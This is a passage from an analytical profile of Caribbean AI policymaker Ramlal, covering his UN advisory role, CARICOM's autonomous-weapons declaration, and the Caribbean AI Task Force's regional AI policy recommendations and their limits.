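The panel's independence has also come into question. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported in September that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest involving links to funders of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The advisory body had wanted a panel that governments could trust to be impartial, especially those without their own experts to check company claims.

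The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has moved more slowly. Its first session was due in Geneva in July 2026, the week after the panel's report, and governments planned the next for New York in 2027, although the advisory body had recommended two meetings a year.

### Ramlal's share of the work

The final report lists Ramlal among the advisory body's members but does not identify who drafted each part. The members wrote that the report had "many authors" and represented a majority consensus, so nobody had to agree with every point. Ramlal, however, told ECLAC he was impressed by how quickly the group reached "a level of unanimity" on the recommendations. He also said that the members and UN staff condensed the consultation material together, and that the recommendations came out of many online meetings.

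The proposed training network most closely matches his duties. It would have offered online courses for university students and young researchers, as well as fellowships at universities and technology companies. The network and the fund also fit the aim he had described to Riley. But GRULAC had also asked for a fund, and the April draft of the Compact already included both a fund and more training. He clearly supported these ideas, but there is no evidence that he originated them.

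His work explaining the process to people in the Caribbean is easier to credit to him personally. At the CTU meeting in April 2024, he presented the draft Compact's AI proposals one by one, including the US$100 million fund. That was more than five months before governments adopted the final text, so Caribbean officials still had time to push for changes.

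## AI policy for the Caribbean

In September 2023, a month before the UN appointed Ramlal, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued a declaration on autonomous weapons. His university credits him with helping on it. He went on to chair the Caribbean AI Task Force, which published its proposals for a common policy in July 2026.

### The declaration on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon uses sensors to select a target and attacks it without a person choosing the exact target, time or place. According to CARICOM (2023), governments discussed these weapons at a two-day conference in Port of Spain and issued the declaration on 6 September. CARICOM's security agency, IMPACS, hosted the event with Trinidad and Tobago's Attorney General's office, the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots.

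The declaration calls for a binding international treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) gives the main terms. The treaty would ban unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, along with any designed or used to apply force against people. It would regulate the rest. Earlier international talks had concentrated on war, but CARICOM states wanted the treaty to also cover policing, border security and the risk of weapons reaching gangs and terrorists.

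UWI says in a conference biography that Ramlal "collaborated with CARICOM IMPACS" on the declaration, but does not specify what he contributed. CARICOM's account of the conference does not mention him.

### The Caribbean AI Task Force

The Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU), an intergovernmental organisation, runs the task force. Sources differ on when it began. The technology podcast ICT Pulse already listed Ramlal as a member of a CTU task force on AI in April 2025. Ramlal's slides, *Final Report on AI Harmonization*, start the timeline in July 2025. CTU (2025) dates the mandate to October 2025, when ministers approved it at the union's 31st General Conference. The most likely explanation is that the group was already working when ministers formally gave it one year to write common policy recommendations and organise a regional forum.

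Ramlal and UWI (2026) both put the membership at 36. The final report lists 37 people because it includes two CARICOM Secretariat staff who are not on Ramlal's slides and omits a Trinidad and Tobago official who is. The vice chair was Christopher Reckord, who also chairs Jamaica's national AI task force. Other members came from governments, telecommunications regulators, universities, a youth network, IBM and the UN's telecommunications agency.

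The members served in a personal capacity, and the government nominees came from seven countries, while CARICOM has 15 member states. The final report's statement that "the Caribbean stands as one voice" is therefore an overstatement. The report contains the agreed advice of a well-connected group, and governments had not negotiated its positions.

The Caribbean AI Task Force released an interim report, *Toward Harmonized AI Policies and Recommendations for the Caribbean*, at the launch of the AIIC on 13 December 2025. After months of consultation, it presented the final version, under the same title, at the first Caribbean AI Forum in St. Augustine on 23 and 24 July 2026.

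### The seven recommendations

| Recommendation | Who would act | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared data and digital infrastructure | Governments and regional institutions | Align data protection laws; study shared computing facilities |
| 2. A common framework for governing AI | CARICOM, with an existing regional body as overseer | Set minimum standards for transparency, risk and government purchasing |
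| 3. Adoption first, advanced innovation later | Governments, investment agencies and "regional authorities" | Make AI cheaper for small businesses; fund research in stages |
| 4. Skills at every level | Governments and universities, led by UWI | Teach basic AI literacy; train specialists; retrain workers at risk |
| 5. Public services as a testing ground | Governments | Start with low-risk services; require AI suppliers to allow audits |
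| 6. AI for disaster warnings | Regional disaster agencies | Study a shared warning system for several hazards |
| 7. One voice in global AI talks | CARICOM and other regional bodies | Agree on a joint position; consider a common AI agreement |

None of this is binding, and the report contains no budget or deadlines. It suggests that money could come from investors willing to wait for returns, partnerships with companies backed by development banks, and a fixed share of the income from publicly funded research.

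The disaster proposal comes closest to a practical plan. It names a lead agency, the Caribbean Disaster Emergency Management Agency, though the task force asked the agency only to "evaluate the feasibility" of a system. The task force also had a cost comparison from the Pacific, where a project to improve weather and warning services cost about US$4.8 million between 2021 and 2024, or roughly US$2 for each of the 2.3 million or so people in the island states it covered. That project paid for much more than AI, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

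The Caribbean AI Task Force's interim report was firmer than the proposals of July 2026. It called for model laws, a regional data centre, an innovation fund and an open-source Caribbean language model. It also proposed an oversight network that would keep a register of approved AI systems and could include a shared enforcement unit. By July 2026, minimum standards that each state could apply flexibly had replaced the model laws, and a study of smaller, distributed facilities had replaced the data centre. Governments were to "evaluate the case" for Caribbean language resources, and the proposals no longer included the register or the enforcement unit.

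The members had also promised ministers a detailed action plan "including timelines and responsibilities". They later explained that costing the work would substitute their judgement for that of the institutions that had to deliver it. This is a fair reason to leave out a budget, but they could still have proposed dates and named a body to oversee the framework. In December they had suggested that CROSQ, CARICOM's standards organisation, could host the oversight network.

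The task force Ramlal chaired proposed that research funding run through universities, and it named the AIIC first among the institutions that could support this work. Ramlal directs the AIIC, which has to earn its own income and could benefit from the proposal. The centre may well be a good choice, but governments would have reason to seek an independent assessment before funding it.

The early government response was supportive but general. At the launch, Jaya Ramoutar of Trinidad and Tobago's Ministry of Public Administration and Artificial Intelligence spoke for the minister, Dominic Smith, who was also president of the CTU. She hoped people would remember the forum as the moment the Caribbean chose "implementation over aspiration". UWI did not report any government representative promising a law, money or a date. According to Ramlal, CARICOM's ministers for information technology had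 recognised the task force's work as important for forming common policies, which falls short of adopting them. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's headline, *Caribbean launches regional AI framework to guide digital future* (2026), could give the impression that a common policy was already in place.

The task force says its interim report helped shape an AI programme for 2026–2030 run by CARICOM and the UN Development Programme. This is plausible, but Ramlal was also working on that programme, so his ideas could also have reached it directly.

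### The case for acting together

At the launch, Ramlal argued that the smallest workable scale for dealing with AI is "not national, it is regional". His argument, as he and the task force have developed it, runs as follows:

1. A Caribbean state has few AI specialists, and many skilled people emigrate.
2. It has little local data. Ramlal told Riley in 2023 that the region's datasets were "extremely minimal" and that people had little incentive to create more.
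3. It lacks computing power. No Caribbean machine appears in the leading public rankings of supercomputers.
4. It cannot easily raise the money. Many Caribbean states count as middle-income countries and so do not qualify for the cheapest development loans.
5. It has little power over foreign suppliers. Most CARICOM states have well under a million people, so a global company could simply leave a market that made costly demands.
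6. Buying foreign systems avoids the cost of building them, but they fit the region poorly, use up foreign currency and leave control of the data abroad.
7. States should therefore share the costs, agree on common rules and negotiate as one market.

The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. The best-known emigration figures come from research the International Monetary Fund published in 2006, which put the loss at more than 70% of highly educated people in some states. The Caribbean AI Task Force sensibly treated these figures as a sign of a lasting problem, not as current rates. It also stated that speech and language models perform measurably worse on Caribbean English and Creoles, but gave no measurements or source.

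The argument about foreign currency also has limits. A regional system would keep more spending in the Caribbean, but its builders would still have to import the chips. A Jamaican company that bought the system from Trinidad and Tobago would usually still be paying for an import.

Ramlal cites figures showing that Latin America and the Caribbean produce 6.6% of world GDP but receive 1.12% of global AI investment. The region therefore gets about a sixth of the share that would be proportional to its GDP. The task force credits both figures to the 2025 edition of the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, which ECLAC publishes with a Chilean research centre.

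These figures cover a region that includes Brazil and Mexico, and they would barely change if every Caribbean state received no AI investment or twice as much. They also weaken the argument, because Brazil alone produces about 2% of world GDP, and even if it received all of the region's AI investment, its share of the world total would be smaller than its share of GDP. Brazil's market is far larger than a united CARICOM's would be. Caribbean states might need to act together, but a bigger market would not be enough to attract investors.

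ECLAC found only five startups in CARICOM in 2023 whose main business was AI. This supports Ramlal's view that the local industry is tiny, though it does not show how much each country's size contributes to the problem.

### Different laws, slow institutions and weak enforcement

Data protection law varies widely among CARICOM states. Eleven of the 15 have passed data protection laws, but only the Bahamas, Barbados and Jamaica have them fully in force with a regulator. Dominica, Haiti and Montserrat have no such law of their own. St. Vincent and the Grenadines passed a privacy act in 2003 but never brought it into force, and Trinidad and Tobago, Ramlal's country, has brought only parts of its 2011 act into force. If hospitals in several states wanted to pool patient records to train a diagnostic system, some would have clear legal duties and others almost none.

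The task force dealt with these differences by proposing minimum standards instead of identical laws. This makes agreement easier but gives up some of the benefit of acting together. A supplier could still face 15 versions of the rules, and states would have less bargaining power if each could make its own exceptions.

Jamaica's example suggests that a single state can make considerable progress on its own. Jamaica set up a national task force, published policy recommendations and rose from 122nd to 93rd in the Oxford Insights index of government AI readiness, while no other CARICOM state reached the top 100. The index measures preparation, so it can't show whether Jamaica could make a large AI company obey its rules. Still, smaller states could copy some of Jamaica's work without waiting for a regional agreement.

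Waiting for CARICOM to act could take years. In January 2026 the host of ICT Pulse raised with Ramlal the long-standing complaint that CARICOM carries out its agreements slowly and unevenly. For example, CARICOM leaders ordered work on a single regional space for information technology in 2014 and approved a plan in 2017, yet in December 2025 the task force still described its job as putting that idea into practice for AI. The proposal for one Caribbean voice in global talks also came late, because the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in the same month as the final report. The next opportunity would be in 2027.

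In 2023, Ramlal told ECLAC that he would welcome common principles for AI like those CARICOM had agreed on autonomous weapons, but that with guiding principles "there can be no monitoring and compliance". He asked how countries could write principles that people would follow, and worried that governments would act only after AI had done some harm.

The 2026 report only partly answers him. The task force described an "implementation gap" in which Caribbean governments make commitments without working out the cost, who is responsible, what to do first and how to check progress. Its own recommendations are strongest on the order of work, such as introducing AI in routine public services before policing. Some name who is responsible, but none include costs or a system for checking whether governments comply.

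Government purchasing is the most promising approach. A ministry can refuse to buy an AI system unless the supplier agrees to an audit, and it can enforce the contract without a new regional law. But this would not cover chatbots people use on their own phones, and each ministry would need someone who can understand an audit.

Ramlal often points out that CARICOM is the only comparable bloc without a collective AI agreement. The task force listed ten agreements from other groups, but only the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention are binding. CARICOM could therefore join the list by signing a non-binding declaration without solving the problem Ramlal identified in 2023.

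### How his views have changed

In the same 2023 interview, Ramlal doubted that "some foundational model" could work across all the islands. A foundation model is a large, general AI system that developers adapt for many uses. He also called safety and privacy concerns "nation specific" and thought each country's digital ministry should make the rules on them.

A year later, Ramlal told ECLAC that the Caribbean needed a harmonised policy and that his lab was building Caribbean models from scratch. The 2025 interim report proposed a single Caribbean language model.

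Ramlal's positions on policy are consistent. In 2023 he already wanted countries to meet and agree on common guidelines, and in 2024 he described the regional policy as a guide for each nation's own strategy. Both statements fit an arrangement in which CARICOM sets shared principles and governments write the detailed rules. His emphasis shifted from national ministries to regional coordination.

A single language model for the region is hard to reconcile with Ramlal's earlier doubt that one model could serve every island. Developers could resolve this by building a shared base model and adapting it to each country's languages and laws. Ramlal has expressed interest in modular systems, which might allow this, but he did not offer it as an explanation. A group wrote the interim report, so its wording may not match his view exactly.

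He also seems to have changed his mind about data. In 2023 he listed public fear among the obstacles to AI, including the fear that big companies would take Caribbean data and give nothing back, and said the region needed to change the public discussion. Two years later, the task force he chaired included "data sovereignty", which reflects a similar concern, among its guiding principles.

Ramlal told Riley in 2023 that the region had no need to compete with companies such as OpenAI and should use AI to strengthen its own industries, such as agriculture and tourism. The final report likewise rejects any attempt to compete in building the most advanced models.

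### The risks he stresses

Ramlal mostly warns about economic and cultural harm. In 2023 he expected AI to displace many jobs and said Caribbean businesses would fall behind if competitors elsewhere adopted it first. In 2024 he said the region's main challenges included unequal access to AI, economic disruption, the emigration of skilled people and the loss of cultural identity.

He sees some of these risks as connected. In his slides on the final report, he warns that workers who lose their jobs to AI often leave the labour force or the region. Jamaica's outsourcing industry is an obvious concern because it employs about 60,000 people, many of them in call-centre and clerical jobs. But the task force cited research by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that found generative AI could fully automate only 2–5% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean, and could make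 workers more productive in another 8–14%.

Ramlal fears that AI will make cultures more alike, because AI systems learn statistical patterns and tend to reproduce the most common ones in their training data. He also thinks AI could help preserve cultures. Many Caribbean families descend from enslaved or indentured people who lost their languages, and he told ECLAC that machine translation could give these families access to books and digital services from Africa and Asia.

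He has said much less about the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI. When ECLAC asked him in 2023 where AI was heading, he mentioned speculation about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking, and then turned to jobs. In the 2024 interview he called AI a technology "whose future we can guide". The weapons declaration demands human control over the use of force, but not over AI systems in general. The UN advisory body considered the danger of losing control of AI while he was a member, but none of the Caribbean task force's seven recommendations deals with it.
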